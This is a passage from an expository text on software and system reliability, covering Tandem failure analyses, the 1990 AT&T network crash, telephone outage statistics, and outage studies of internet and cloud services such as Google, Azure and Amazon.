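Lee and Iyer estimated the effect of the repeats with a mathematical model of an imaginary eight-processor system. The system had 0.32 software failures a year, and a halted processor was back in service after 20 minutes. They chose these values to reproduce the 30-year software MTBF in Gray's 1990 census, so the model predicts relative changes, not absolute reliability. It predicted that removing all the repeats would triple the software MTBF.

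One can check this by hand. Of the 174 failures, 18 brought down the whole system, so outages come at a rate of

0.32 × 18/174 = 0.033 a year, or one in 30 years.

Twelve of the 18 were repeats of known faults. Without those, the rate is

0.32 × 6/174 = 0.011 a year, or one in about 91 years.

The factor of three is based on 18 events. If chance decided which of them were repeats, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 7.5. No vendor could achieve the full factor, because some customers will run into a new fault again before a fix exists.

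Repair speed, which matters greatly when copies fail independently, had almost no effect in the model because unrelated failures hardly ever coincided. At 0.32 failures a year, the chance of a second, unrelated failure during a 20-minute repair is about one in 80,000, while the chance that a single fault brings down the whole system is about one in ten. Repairing a processor in ten minutes would reduce only the first of these chances. Reducing the share of failures that stopped both copies, or the share of double halts that cut off the discs, helped nearly as much as reducing the number of failures by the same percentage.

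Lee and Iyer also found that eliminating faults in which a programmer had left out a necessary step would have lengthened the software MTBF by 47%. More than half of that gain would have come from fixing programs that used addresses before setting them. Eliminating faults in which the designers had not foreseen a legitimate situation would have lengthened the MTBF by 35%, but most of these failures came from simple oversights, such as not allowing for a user's program passing a wrong value, rather than from race conditions or timing. The process pairs had coped with the subtle bugs, and the whole-system outages came largely from errors that Lee and Iyer thought more inspection and testing could find.

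### Most bugs are rare, most failures are not

Nearly three quarters of the reports described known faults. This seems to contradict the 1984 IBM study by Ed Adams that Gray had cited, in which most bugs had a very slim chance of "rediscovery" by a second customer.

The two findings are compatible because Adams's conclusion is about the typical bug, while Lee and Iyer's percentage is a share of failures. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 bugs cause one failure each and the other 20 cause a hundred each. Then 98% of the bugs are never rediscovered, but 1,980 of the 2,980 failures, or 66%, are repeats. Adams's data were similarly skewed. Hatton, who returned to the study more than fifteen years later, reported that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures Adams observed, and that a third of the faults caused failures so rarely that in practice they never would.

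Open-source software shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Rediscovery Datasets* (Sadat, Bener and Miranskyy, 2017) covers about 914,000 defect reports from three groups of projects, Apache, Eclipse and KDE, and links reports of the same defect. For Apache, users reported 38,017 defects once and 2,416 more than once, so 94% had no second report. The figure for KDE is 91%, although one defect had 405 further reports. Some of the defects reported once will be reported again, since rediscoveries can come years after the first report.

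Repeats made up 8% of all Apache reports and 23% of KDE's, far below Tandem's 72%. Reporting habits probably account for much of the difference. People who find their crash already reported in a public database have little reason to report it again, while a Tandem customer with a halted processor wanted help even if the fault was known. Lee and Iyer's Tandem sample also included only failures that halted at least one processor.

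Most of the benefit of fixing bugs therefore comes from a few fixes, but the vendor cannot tell which bug will next cause frequent failures until that bug has stopped a customer's system.

### Fewer Heisenbugs in open-source applications

Evidence from open-source programs is much less encouraging for process pairs. In a late-1990s sample of 139 bugs from the public records of the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, the great majority were Bohrbugs. All 139 were serious enough to crash the program, make it hang, cause an error or create a security problem.

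| Program | Bugs | Struck every time | Depended on a lasting condition | Depended on a passing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 50 | 36 | 7 | 7 (14%) |
| GNOME | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 (7%) |
| MySQL | 44 | 38 | 4 | 2 (5%) |
| All | 139 | 113 | 14 | 12 (9%) |

One version of Apache crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when a user asked it to count the entries in an empty table. A backup that repeated either request would also crash. A lasting condition, such as a full disc, would normally still be there when the backup tried again. Only the 12 bugs in the last column, mostly races and slow or interrupted network connections, were likely to disappear on a retry. The share of Bohrbugs stayed about the same in successive versions of Apache and MySQL, although Gray had expected testing and use to remove them. New features may have introduced new Bohrbugs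 as fast as the programmers removed old ones.

The contrast between 9% and Tandem's 74 to 82% is less stark than it looks. The classification of the open-source bugs is based on reports and source code, and no one tested the programs with a backup. It also counts each bug once, however many failures it caused. Users may not report crashes they can't reproduce, so Heisenbugs may be undercounted, whereas Tandem's analysts had memory dumps and could study a crash that had happened only once. Only 14 of the 100 distinct faults in GUARDIAN were race or timing problems, the same proportion as Apache bugs triggered by passing conditions.

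The definition of survival also differs. The open-source figures assume that a backup inherits the program's exact state and must complete every request. Tandem's backups often started with only the information that programmers had chosen to send, and they could leave an operator's failed command undone. By the stricter standard, the only clear successes in Lee and Iyer's data are the 40 cases in which the backup repeated the work. These make up 24% of the 169 failures, still well above the open-source figure of 9%. More thorough testing at Tandem may explain some of the remaining difference, since testing removes more Bohrbugs than Heisenbugs.

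Unlike the programs that run on it, an operating system deals directly with devices and with many programs at once, so more of its faults depend on timing and on the state of the machine. The two also differ in how often recovery is possible without knowledge of the program and without users noticing. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) found such recovery impossible for more than 90% of the application faults they studied, but for only 3 to 15% of the operating system faults.

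To lose no work, a recovery system has to save the program's state often. But a fault may damage that state some time before the program crashes. If the system saves in between, the program restarts with the damaged state and is likely to crash again. In *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, Chandra and Chen (2002) examined how often this kind of damage is saved. They found that checkpoints and logs worked well for faults in the operating system and badly for faults in the application.

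The figures for GUARDIAN are therefore a poor guide to the programs that Tandem's customers wrote. Gray's preferred design would have avoided part of the problem, because a backup that starts with no record of the work in progress cannot inherit the first copy's damaged memory. But the backup must still carry out the original request, and if that request triggers a Bohrbug, the backup will fail at the same point as the first copy.

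## The US telephone network: the AT&T crash of 1990 and two years of outage reports

For decades AT&T expected each of its telephone switches, the computers that connect calls, to be out of service for at most two hours in 40 years (Kuhn, 1997, *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*). That is three minutes a year, or an availability of 99.9994%. A Tandem system with a ninety-minute outage every 3.8 years would be down for about 24 minutes a year.

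To meet this target, the switches had duplicate hardware, and about half of their software was for detecting and correcting errors. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) describes AT&T's long-distance network as 114 large switches, called 4ESS switches, with up to 14 possible routes for each call. AT&T had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down. The switches set up calls by exchanging messages over a separate data network, called the signalling network.

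### The crash of 15 January 1990

In mid-December 1989, AT&T loaded new software into all 114 switches. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed on an explanation of the change by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. Under the old software, a switch that had recovered from a fault sent out a message that it was working again, and the other switches double-checked this. Under the new software, it simply began sending calls, and the other switches took the first call as the sign that it was back, which let them react faster.

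AT&T's official account, which Kemp (1990) posted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*, gives the following sequence.

1. At about 2:30 p.m., a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and sent messages asking the switches around it to hold their calls.
2. The New York switch recovered and began sending call attempts. When the first one reached a neighbouring switch, a processor there began updating its record of which switches were working.
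3. Because of a bug, that processor was vulnerable for several seconds. Two call attempts from New York within a hundredth of a second damaged some of its data, and it went out of service to restart.
4. The processor had a duplicate, which took over. Another closely spaced pair of call attempts then hit the duplicate, and the switch lost its connection to the signalling network.
5. When this switch recovered, it too began sending call attempts, which caused the same failure in its own neighbours.

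Switches across the country kept recovering and failing again for nine hours. Standard procedures didn't help, and at first nobody understood why the switches were failing. Engineers stabilized the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. The last link was clear at 11:30 p.m. The next day, AT&T put the previous program back.

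AT&T counted 148 million calls dialled that Monday, of which 83 million (56%) went through (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*). The other 65 million probably include many repeated attempts by the same people, and Burke puts the number of blocked calls lower, at 50 million. Traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday, so unusually heavy traffic did not cause the crash.

### A bug in the recovery code

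Burke prints a simplified version of the faulty program. It was supposed to process each incoming message and set up pointers (the addresses of the data it would need) before using that data. If a second message arrived while the program was still processing the first, a misplaced "break" instruction made it skip those steps, so it used the wrong addresses and overwrote other data. Using addresses before setting them had also caused many of the halts in Tandem's GUARDIAN.

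The faulty instruction had an effect only when another switch had just come back into service. Such code seldom runs, so ordinary use tests it much less than the code that handles every call. AT&T had tested the update rigorously in the laboratory, and it had then run for a month, including the busy Christmas season, without major trouble. AT&T's chairman, Robert Allen, said the bug seemed to be in a new backup feature meant to make the network more reliable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990).

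This was a Heisenbug, since it depended on the exact timing of two messages. The duplicate processor still failed because it took over the same stream of calls that had just stopped the first processor, and the condition that triggered the bug was still present.

Reducing the traffic helped because halving it removes about three quarters of the dangerous pairs, meaning call attempts that arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other. Suppose a recovered switch sends a neighbour five call attempts a second, at random moments, and the neighbour is vulnerable for four seconds. The neighbour receives 20 attempts, each with about a 5% chance of being followed by another within a hundredth of a second, so one dangerous pair arrives on average. At half the rate, it receives 10 attempts, each with about a 2.5% chance, so the average falls to a quarter of a pair. The chain reaction dies out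 once each failing switch brings down fewer than one other on average.

More switches of the same kind would not have protected the network, because they would have run the same program. Spare routes are useful when most switches on them are working. Following the fail-fast principle, a switch that detected damaged data shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem, but its return to service produced the calls that stopped its neighbours. The separate networks of AT&T's competitors, MCI and Sprint, did not crash. Customers could reach them by dialling an access code, although AT&T's operators at first refused to give out the codes.

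A protective mechanism and a difficult recovery also worsened an AT&T outage in 2024. According to the FCC, AT&T Mobility made a configuration error during a network change on 22 February. Three minutes later the network entered "protect mode", which was meant to shield other services, and disconnected every device. Engineers took nearly two hours to undo the change. The flood of phones trying to re-register then overwhelmed the registration systems, and full service took at least 12 hours to return. Cloud services have had similar failures during recovery.

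### Counting the outages of 1990 and 1991

More large telephone outages followed in 1991. In June, two failures at opposite ends of the country cut off local service to 8 million people. Time magazine reported that DSC Communications, a maker of signalling equipment, blamed flaws in its own software for that summer's outages. Nobody knew how often such outages happened, so a congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out.

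GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) surveyed the companies that ran most of the US network. The companies reported 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that each lasted at least 15 minutes and affected at least 10,000 customers. Software problems caused 198 of these outages (20%) but accounted for 37.0 million of the 69.3 million customers affected (53%). A single outage, almost certainly the AT&T crash, affected 21.7 million customers. Without it, software problems still account for 32% of affected customers, more than any other cause.

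In 1992 the FCC began requiring telephone companies to report large outages. The threshold was at first 50,000 customers and soon became 30,000.

### Two years of reports

Kuhn analysed the FCC reports from April 1992 to March 1994. Besides counting outages, he calculated customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes.

| Cause | Outages | Average customers affected | Average duration | Customer-minutes |
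|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 (25%) | 182,000 | 2.5 hours | 2,349 million (14%) |
| Errors by other people | 73 (24%) | 84,000 | 6.0 hours | 2,416 million (14%) |
| Hardware | 56 (19%) | 96,000 | 2.7 hours | 1,211 million (7%) |
| Software | 44 (14%) | 118,000 | 2.0 hours | 356 million (2%) |
| Acts of nature | 32 (11%) | 159,000 | 13.8 hours | 3,124 million (18%) |
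| Overload | 18 (6%) | 277,000 | 18.7 hours | 7,527 million (44%) |
| Vandalism | 3 (1%) | 86,000 | 7.6 hours | 111 million (1%) |
| All causes | 303 | | | 17,093 million |

Human error caused about half of the outages but only 28% of the customer-minutes lost, while overload caused few outages but 44% of the lost minutes. The rankings differ because counting outages ignores their size. The average overload accounted for 418 million customer-minutes and the average software outage for 8 million. The software outages that affected the most customers tended to be short, which limited the customer-minutes lost.

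Kuhn explains, however, that the overload figure is too high. When demand exceeds a switch's capacity, calls in progress continue and only some new calls fail, but the companies reported every customer the switch served as affected. Telephone companies also accept some overload because extra capacity costs money. The availability target for local networks was only 99.93%, which allows about six hours of downtime a year. Without overloads, human error accounts for about half of the outages and about half of the customer-minutes, and software accounts for 4% of the customer-minutes.

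Outsiders caused half of that human error. Most of their errors were cable cuts (64 in all), usually made by someone digging in the wrong place. A cut cable takes hours to repair, whereas company staff can often reverse their own mistakes quickly. Outages caused by staff lasted less than half as long on average as those caused by outsiders, but affected more than twice as many customers.

Software's share also depends on what counts as a software failure. When staff installed mismatched versions, made mistakes during an upgrade or entered wrong data, Kuhn counted the outage as human error. Moving these 31 outages, which total 1,130 million customer-minutes, to software would raise its share from 14% to 25% of outages and from 2% to 9% of customer-minutes. In Kuhn's data, faults in the program code itself therefore caused little downtime, about a third as much as errors in changing the software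 and its data.

Of the 44 software failures, 31 happened while a switch was recovering from another problem. Switches spend very little time in recovery, so the software was far more likely to fail in an hour of recovery than in an hour of normal operation. These failures suggest that the weakness behind the 1990 crash was common. They don't by themselves show that recovery code did more harm than good, because the reports leave out the many recoveries that succeeded.

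### Why software caused so little downtime

Software does not always become the main cause of outages once the hardware is redundant. It caused 62% of reported outages in Tandem's 1990 census but was not the main cause in Kuhn's data on the telephone network. Kuhn gives several reasons for the network's good record. Switch manufacturers developed and checked their software unusually carefully. When errors did occur, built-in recovery programs dealt with many of them. Operators watched the switches around the clock, and the manufacturers' engineers could correct a switch's software from thousands of miles away. Simply restarting the switch fixed many software failures, at least for a while.

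Kuhn also credits dynamic rerouting, in which switches send calls around a part of the network that has failed. This makes the network "loosely coupled", meaning that its parts can tolerate delays and find alternatives when one of them stops. Rerouting requires switches to constantly exchange information about one another, and the crash of 1990 spread through this kind of exchange. Rerouting cannot help customers whose local switch has failed, because their telephones have no other connection. Local switches were involved in more than 600 of the 1,006 outages in the GAO survey, but those outages affected only a quarter of the customers. This is consistent with rerouting having kept most failures local.

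These explanations are plausible, but Kuhn had no comparable network without rerouting or recovery software, so he could not measure how much each explanation contributed. His estimate that the network's overall availability exceeded 99.999% is also hard to reconcile with his table. A loss of 17,093 million customer-minutes over two years would match that estimate only if the network had about 1.6 billion customers, several times the US population. With about 150 million customers, the estimate would roughly fit hardware and software failures alone.

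A larger problem is that Kuhn's two years included no outage like the AT&T crash. If 21.7 million customers lost service for nine hours in 1990, the crash amounted to about 11,700 million customer-minutes, 33 times the total for all the software outages in his data. Adding it to the table would raise software's share of customer-minutes from 2% to 42%, or to 27% if only half of those customers were affected. Software's small share in an ordinary two-year period is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a rare bug that stops many switches at once.

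Enriquez, Brown and Patterson, in *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, repeated Kuhn's analysis with 179 outage reports from 2000. They added the number of blocked calls, which better reflects how many people tried to use the telephone. Human error caused 54% of outages, 63% of customer-minutes and 64% of blocked calls. Software accounted for between 7% and 8% on all three measures, while overload fell to 1% of customer-minutes. Some of the difference may arise because they excluded four outliers, since a few extreme outages can account for much of the total customer-minutes.

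European figures vary just as much from year to year. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reports 188 major incidents in 2024, up from 156 in 2023. System failures, which include hardware faults and software bugs, rose from 96 to 113, but the user-hours lost to them fell from 3,439 million to 548 million. Cable cuts were the most frequent technical cause in 2024, with 41 incidents and 331 million lost user-hours. Faulty software changes and updates caused fewer incidents but more lost user-hours, 515 million. The companies classed some of these changes as human errors and others as system failures.

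## Internet and cloud services: what incident records from 2003 onward show

The telephone studies relied on outage reports that companies had to file with a regulator. Nobody had collected such reports for internet services, so *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) is based on the internal records of three large services, which it identifies by cover names. Online was a portal with email and newsgroups, Content hosted material for customers around the world, and ReadMostly served users who mostly read and seldom added anything. All three ran on ordinary hardware in several data centres, with spare machines to take over from failed ones.

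Oppenheimer and colleagues treated operators as a component of the system, so a wrong command counted as a component failure, like a broken disc. They recorded an outage whenever a failure could keep users from some part of the service or slowed it badly, and attributed each outage to the first component that failed.

| Service | Period | Component failures | Outages | Component failures that became outages | Leading cause of outages |
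|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 7 months | 296 | 40 | 14% | Operator error |
| Content | 3 months | 205 | 56 | 27% | Operator error |
| ReadMostly | 6 months | Not supplied | 21 | | Network (76%) |

Content had an outage about every day and a half, Online every five days and ReadMostly every nine. These counts are not comparable with Tandem's, because a Tandem outage stopped a whole system, whereas here the loss of one feature, such as newsgroups, counted as an outage.

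Oppenheimer and colleagues added five more months of data from Online, with 21 outages, to their analysis of causes. They found the shares of outages due to operator error and software at Online and Content "strikingly similar" to the 42% and 25%, respectively, in Gray's 1985 table.

### Why redundancy masks operator errors least

Hardware and software failures outnumbered operator errors among the component failures at these services, but redundancy hid most of the hardware and software failures from users and a much smaller share of the operator errors. For example, if a service had 80 hardware and software failures and 20 operator errors, and redundancy hid 90% of the first group and half of the second, users would notice eight hardware and software failures and ten operator errors.

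Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed the difference to what operators work on. When a front-end machine breaks, the service sends its users to another one. But operators often edit files that control all or much of the service, such as a configuration file that every front-end machine reads. A mistake in that file gives every machine the same wrong setting, so there is no healthy copy to switch to. At each service, more than half of the operator errors that led to outages were configuration errors, and at one service nearly all were.

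In one case, an operator at Online set up a mail server without the program that looks up usernames, not knowing that newsgroups depended on it. The server could no longer confirm who had written a newsgroup post, so it discarded the posts without warning. The fault was discovered only when users noticed that their posts were missing. A second mail server with the same settings would have discarded them too.

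Most of these errors happened during ordinary maintenance, such as replacing hardware or upgrading software. Only a few happened while operators were fixing another problem, although Bartlett had said mistakes were common at such times on Tandem systems.

When an operator error affects only part of a service, extra equipment can help, though not always equipment of the same kind. An operator at Online accidentally shut down three of the six front-end servers for one group of users by giving each server the same command. Nobody could switch the servers back on remotely, so an operator had to travel to the data centre, and that group's service ran at half its normal performance for 37 minutes. A separate way of controlling the servers would have ended the problem much sooner.

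Operator errors also often took much longer to repair than other failures. A restart or a spare part fixes many hardware and software failures, but somebody has to find a wrong setting before they can correct it. The comparison is rough, because operators work faster on problems they consider urgent and the repair times exclude the time before anyone noticed the problem. In Kuhn's telephone data, by contrast, outages from staff mistakes lasted about as long as those from hardware.

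### The service with few operator errors

The network caused 16 of the 21 outages (76%) at ReadMostly. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed the near absence of other causes to simpler and better-tested software, more spare machines and fewer day-to-day changes. If most operator errors happen during changes, a service that changes little should have few of them, which is consistent with ReadMostly's record. But with only three services in the study, the effect of fewer changes is hard to separate from that of better software.

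Redundancy failed to mask network failures for other reasons. The services rarely had duplicate network paths within a site. Outside the site, links they had bought as separate could share a physical line near the data centre, as Northwest Airlines' links did. Unlike fail-fast components, networks also seldom stop completely when they fail. An overloaded device may drop some messages and deliver others, so the service becomes slow or works only intermittently.

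Oppenheimer and colleagues examined 40 outages at Online and judged which remedies could have prevented or shortened each one. More testing of the running service would have helped in 26. Such a test might post an article to a newsgroup and check that it appears, which would have exposed the misconfigured mail server. Better detection and reporting of failures would have helped in more than ten outages, and more redundancy in nine. They made these judgements in hindsight. They also considered additions to what Online already had, so the redundancy count is a poor measure of the value of its existing spare machines.

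### The loss of a database with two backups

During the study, one of the services lost its entire problem-tracking database. It kept the main copy on one machine and copied it to a second machine every night. A third copy was supposed to go to tape, but a configuration problem had kept the tape backup from running for a year and a half. Staff gave fixing the tape backup a low priority because the second machine still held a copy. One evening the disc with the main copy failed, and later that night an operator who did not know this wiped the second machine to reinstall its software.

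Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that unrelated failures do sometimes coincide. This coincidence was less surprising than it looks because the tape backup had been awaiting repair for 18 months. The formula for a repaired pair applies only if somebody starts repairing a failed copy at once. The operator would presumably not have wiped the machine knowing that it held the last copy, but had no way of knowing this because redundancy had hidden the failures from the staff as well as the users.

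Operators' records of problems were also unreliable. Operators often filled in the forms incorrectly, and their entries for root cause, start time and end time contradicted their own written accounts. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore read the accounts and ignored the entries. Studies that only count the codes on such forms, as a telephone regulator might, contain the same errors.

### 597 outages in the news

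Few companies will share their internal outage records, so studies that rely on them cover few services. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues used public information instead in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016). They picked 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook and Amazon's cloud, and searched the web for outages of each one in every month from 2009 to 2015. They found 1,247 news articles and company reports describing 597 unplanned outages.

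Of these outages, 355 (59%) had no stated cause. The other 242 had 340 causes in total, because some had more than one. Gunawi and colleagues gave percentages of the 340 causes, which puts upgrades at 16%. The shares below are percentages of the 242 outages, so they add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Outages | Share of outages with a stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 21% |
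| Bugs | 51 | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 14% |
| Too much traffic | 31 | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 9% |
| Attack or other security problem | 17 | 7% |
| Human error | 14 | 6% |
| Storage | 13 | 5% |
| Server | 11 | 5% |
| Natural disaster or other outside event | 9 | 4% |
| Other hardware | 5 | 2% |

The top three causes are too close to rank, and the 355 outages without a stated cause could change the order of the whole table. Upgrades contributed to 9% of all outages if none of those 355 involved an upgrade, and to 69% if all of them did.

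Gunawi and colleagues found a much lower rate of human error than studies had reported 15 years earlier, though they still called for more automation and safety checks. Most of the drop may come from their labelling. They used only what a report stated, so they classified an outage "due to a configuration problem" under configuration and not under human error, even if an operator had typed the wrong setting. The overlaps they list imply that an upgrade, a configuration problem or a human error contributed to about 85 of the 242 outages, or 35%. That is closer to administration's share in Gray's 1985 table, though the classes don't match exactly, because software sometimes corrupted a configuration without an operator's involvement.

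Upgrades often failed in ways that tests had not revealed. Developers had tested the new software by itself, without the other programs, real traffic and data present in service. Automation prevented some mistakes but introduced others, as when a bug in a Dropbox upgrade script caused it to reinstall machines that were in use.

The services were far less available than a telephone switch. Counting only outages of known length, 25 of the 32 services averaged more than 8.8 hours of downtime a year, an availability below 99.9%, and two were below 99%. True downtime will have been higher, since the press doesn't report every outage. But Gunawi and colleagues included partial failures, such as users being unable to log in, so a service could be recorded as down while many people were using it.

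Gunawi and colleagues found that older services had outages too, but their data can't confirm or contradict Gray's observation that new systems fail more often. They added up outages by the age of the service without dividing by the number of services of that age, and the press pays more attention to large, established services.

### When the takeover fails

These services had spare servers, network links, power supplies and even spare data centres. Gunawi and colleagues concluded that a spare prevents an outage only if the system detects the failure, the system switches over to the spare, and the spare works. For each of these conditions, they describe outages in which it was not met.

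Engineers failed to detect problems they had not thought to monitor. Amazon tracked the number of requests to read and write data in its S3 storage service, but not the number to check users' identities. A surge of identity checks, which take a lot of computing, overloaded the service. Elsewhere, security certificates expired without anyone noticing.

In 2011, an Amazon data centre in Ireland failed to switch to backup power after a power company transformer broke. A controller could not synchronize the backup generators, so they did not take the load. In another case, switching to a new data centre worked, but its cache held none of the frequently used data, so every request went to the main database and overloaded it.

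Separate faults sometimes disabled the spares. In one Google outage, a storage problem and a cut cable disabled two of the three copies of some data. The system could save data only if a majority of the copies agreed, so the one remaining copy was not enough. The three-engined aircraft illustrated this weakness of majority systems.

In other cases, the same bug disabled both the primary and the spare. At Amazon in 2012, a group of storage servers kept trying to contact a server that was no longer there. Each attempt used a little memory that the program never released, so all the servers gradually ran short. The monitoring program that should have caught the leak also had a bug. Having separate copies did not help, because they all kept trying to reach the same missing server.

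One can estimate how often failed takeovers would cause outages. Suppose that detection, switching and the spare each work 99% of the time. All three then work in 97% of failures, and the other 3% of recoveries fail. If two copies share the work, each fails once a year, and every failed recovery stops the service, an outage happens about once in 17 years. The formula for a repaired pair gave 183 years for such copies with one-day repairs, because it leaves out failed takeovers. Adding a third copy to share the work would shorten the interval to about 11 years, because there would be three failures a year to recover from instead of two.

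Nobody can tell from news reports how close real services come to 99%, because successful takeovers are not reported. Gunawi and colleagues show how takeovers fail, but they could not count the ones that succeeded.

Recovery can also create so much work that it causes or prolongs an outage, as it did in AT&T's network. At Facebook in 2010, engineers changed a stored setting, and every client machine rejected the new value as invalid. The machines then all queried the database for the right value. The queries overwhelmed the database, and each one that failed triggered another. After a long outage, millions of waiting users may reconnect at once and bring the service down again.

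### Failures during changes to Google's networks

Google's engineers write a detailed internal report on each new kind of large network failure. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analyses all 103 reports from a two-year period. In nearly 70 of these failures, staff or software were carrying out a planned operation, such as an upgrade or a repair, on the part of the network that failed. Software bugs contributed to nearly 35, and some failures involved both a bug and a planned operation.

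An operation in progress during a failure did not necessarily cause it, but the two would rarely coincide on the same part of the network by chance, because staff scheduled only 58 operations in a typical week across Google's global network. Dividing the failures by the operations would not give a valid risk per operation, because the 58 exclude some automated operations and Google writes no report when an earlier failure recurs. Leaving out these repeats could matter substantially, since most of the reports in Lee and Iyer's Tandem sample described known faults.

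About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. Google's target for its most important traffic was a few minutes of downtime a month, so one such failure could use up the allowance for several months.

One failure began with routine electrical work at a site that had three copies of the software controlling its switches.

1. Staff turned off one of the routers that connected the copies, in order to change its power cables.
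2. A second router was ready to take over, but it waited longer before doing so than the copies waited to hear from each other. Two copies each concluded that the other had stopped, and both took charge.
3. A monitoring program noticed that there were two copies in charge and resolved the conflict.
4. Because of a bug, the copy that ended up in charge had wrong information about the switches. It gave them wrong instructions, and the site lost all its traffic.
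5. Google moved the traffic to its other long-distance network, which did not have enough capacity and began to lose data.

Each waiting time was reasonable by itself, and the two caused trouble together only while a router was out of service. As with the AT&T crash, the bug was in code that runs only during a recovery.

Govindan and colleagues recommended changing Google's network continuously in small steps, together with better testing, risk assessment and monitoring. They believed that this had made the network more robust. Most of Gray's customers had preferred to leave their systems alone, but Google could not, because traffic was growing and some part of the network needed an upgrade nearly every day.

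### Making a bad change hit one copy at a time

Google later built CAPA ("containment and prevention architecture") to control such changes. Liu, Scott and colleagues report in *CAPA* that planned operations had caused at least 58% of the outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018. Engineers knew how to make changes safely, but with hundreds of them working on dozens of subsystems, somebody would occasionally skip a precaution. The system enforces the precautions by making every change pass through a small set of programs.

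These programs first check that the person or program requesting the change has permission, and that not too many parts of the worldwide network are changing at once. They require traffic to move away from the equipment before anyone works on it, and they refuse the request if the remaining equipment could not carry the load. During the change they monitor the network's health, and they can reverse some kinds of change automatically.

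Such rules are necessary because operators repair and update networks so often. Google repaired hardware in an average data-centre network every 35 minutes, or about 15,000 times a year. It installed new software on the network's controllers every two weeks and on its switches every four weeks.

Over five years, the total duration of incidents from planned operations fell by 82% relative to the size of the network. The yearly number of incidents fell by more than 73%. CAPA's designers reviewed past outages and judged that it could have prevented 84% of them or made them less severe. They were assessing their own system and had no similar network without CAPA for comparison. Still, declines this large are hard to explain by chance, and the designers say CAPA was their main investment in reliability during the period.

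Redundancy fails to mask operator errors because a wrong setting can reach every copy at once. CAPA addresses this by applying a change to one data centre first. If the setting is wrong, only one copy fails, and the others can take over while the system reverses the change. This works only if the harm appears quickly. CAPA's designers also warn of "slow wrecks", in which service gradually worsens during a rollout and nobody stops it.

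Data centres must still exchange information about which network routes are open, so Google gave its border routers fixed backup routes to use if that exchange fails. The programs that approve changes are also shared, and a bug in them could let the same bad change through everywhere.

### Bugs behind incidents at Microsoft Azure

Bugs were the most common cause of serious incidents at Microsoft's cloud service Azure over six months in 2018, from March to September. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu, Lu and colleagues examined the 112 incidents that bugs caused, about 40% of the total. Some of the 112 did not affect outside customers.

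The largest group, 31%, concerned the handling of failures in other components. In 43% of these incidents, a program could not handle an error that another component reported. In 29%, a component hung and no monitoring program detected it. In another 17%, data became corrupted and nothing checked for it. When error-handling code contributed to an incident, it ignored the error, overreacted to it or contained a bug, about equally often. Detection and switching over, the first two of Gunawi's three steps, depend on such code.

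Another 21% of the incidents came from mismatched data formats. Cloud services consist of many programs that different teams update at different times. For example, a program that used to return an empty list when a search found nothing may return a "not found" error after an update, and the programs that rely on it stop working. Switching to another copy of the updated program does not help, because it returns the same error. Gradual updates don't remove this risk, and while one is under way, old and new versions have to exchange data correctly.

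Timing bugs caused 13% of the 112 incidents. Many were races between machines that changed the same stored data, such as firewall rules or database tables, rather than the classic races within one machine. The share is close to that in Tandem's GUARDIAN, where 14% of distinct faults were race or timing problems. The 13% probably understates how common timing bugs were, because the records cover only serious incidents and would not include a bug that a takeover hid.

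Wrong entries in configuration files caused very few of the incidents, which seems to contradict the studies of Google and of the three internet services. The number is low partly because the sample includes only incidents that Microsoft attributed to bugs. The researchers also point out that Microsoft's tools, including programs that check network configurations, catch many faults before they reach customers. If those tools explain the low number, configuration errors are easier to prevent than the older studies suggest.

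Staff ended 56% of the incidents without correcting the faulty code, according to a detailed summary of *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), though programmers may have fixed the bugs later. Sometimes staff went back to an earlier version of the program, or repaired or deleted damaged data. Most often they restarted programs, moved work to other machines or added capacity. A process pair does something similar automatically and within seconds, but it can't choose among several remedies.

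*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) covers hundreds of serious incidents at another large cloud service, with hundreds of millions of users. Many lasted a long time because existing methods did not detect the problem or limit the damage quickly enough.

### Why power still leads one list

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025), the most recent academic collection, combines failure reports from users and operators of cloud services, websites and online games in order to depend less on the reporting habits of either group. In these reports, the services people use directly fail less often than the infrastructure services beneath them. The upper services may be masking failures below them, and infrastructure operators may also report small failures more faithfully. Either explanation would make failure counts depend on the level of service being counted.

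Rankings by cause also differ between sources. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centres, surveys their operators every year. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power was the leading cause of data-centre outages, at 45%. In Gunawi's list, power contributed to 9% of outages, and at the three services of 2003 it caused none. One of those services lost power at a site, but its other sites kept it running.

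Donnellan and colleagues asked about several kinds of outage, and each has a different leading cause.

| What the question or count covered | Answers or reports | Leading cause |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre's most recent outage with an impact | 96 | Power, 45% |
| The most common cause of an organization's IT service outages | 403 | Network, 23% (power 21%) |
| Outages of cloud and other outside providers (up to three causes) | 59 | Software or configuration error, 54% |
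| Outages in public reports in 2025 | 122 | Damage to fibre-optic and other cables |

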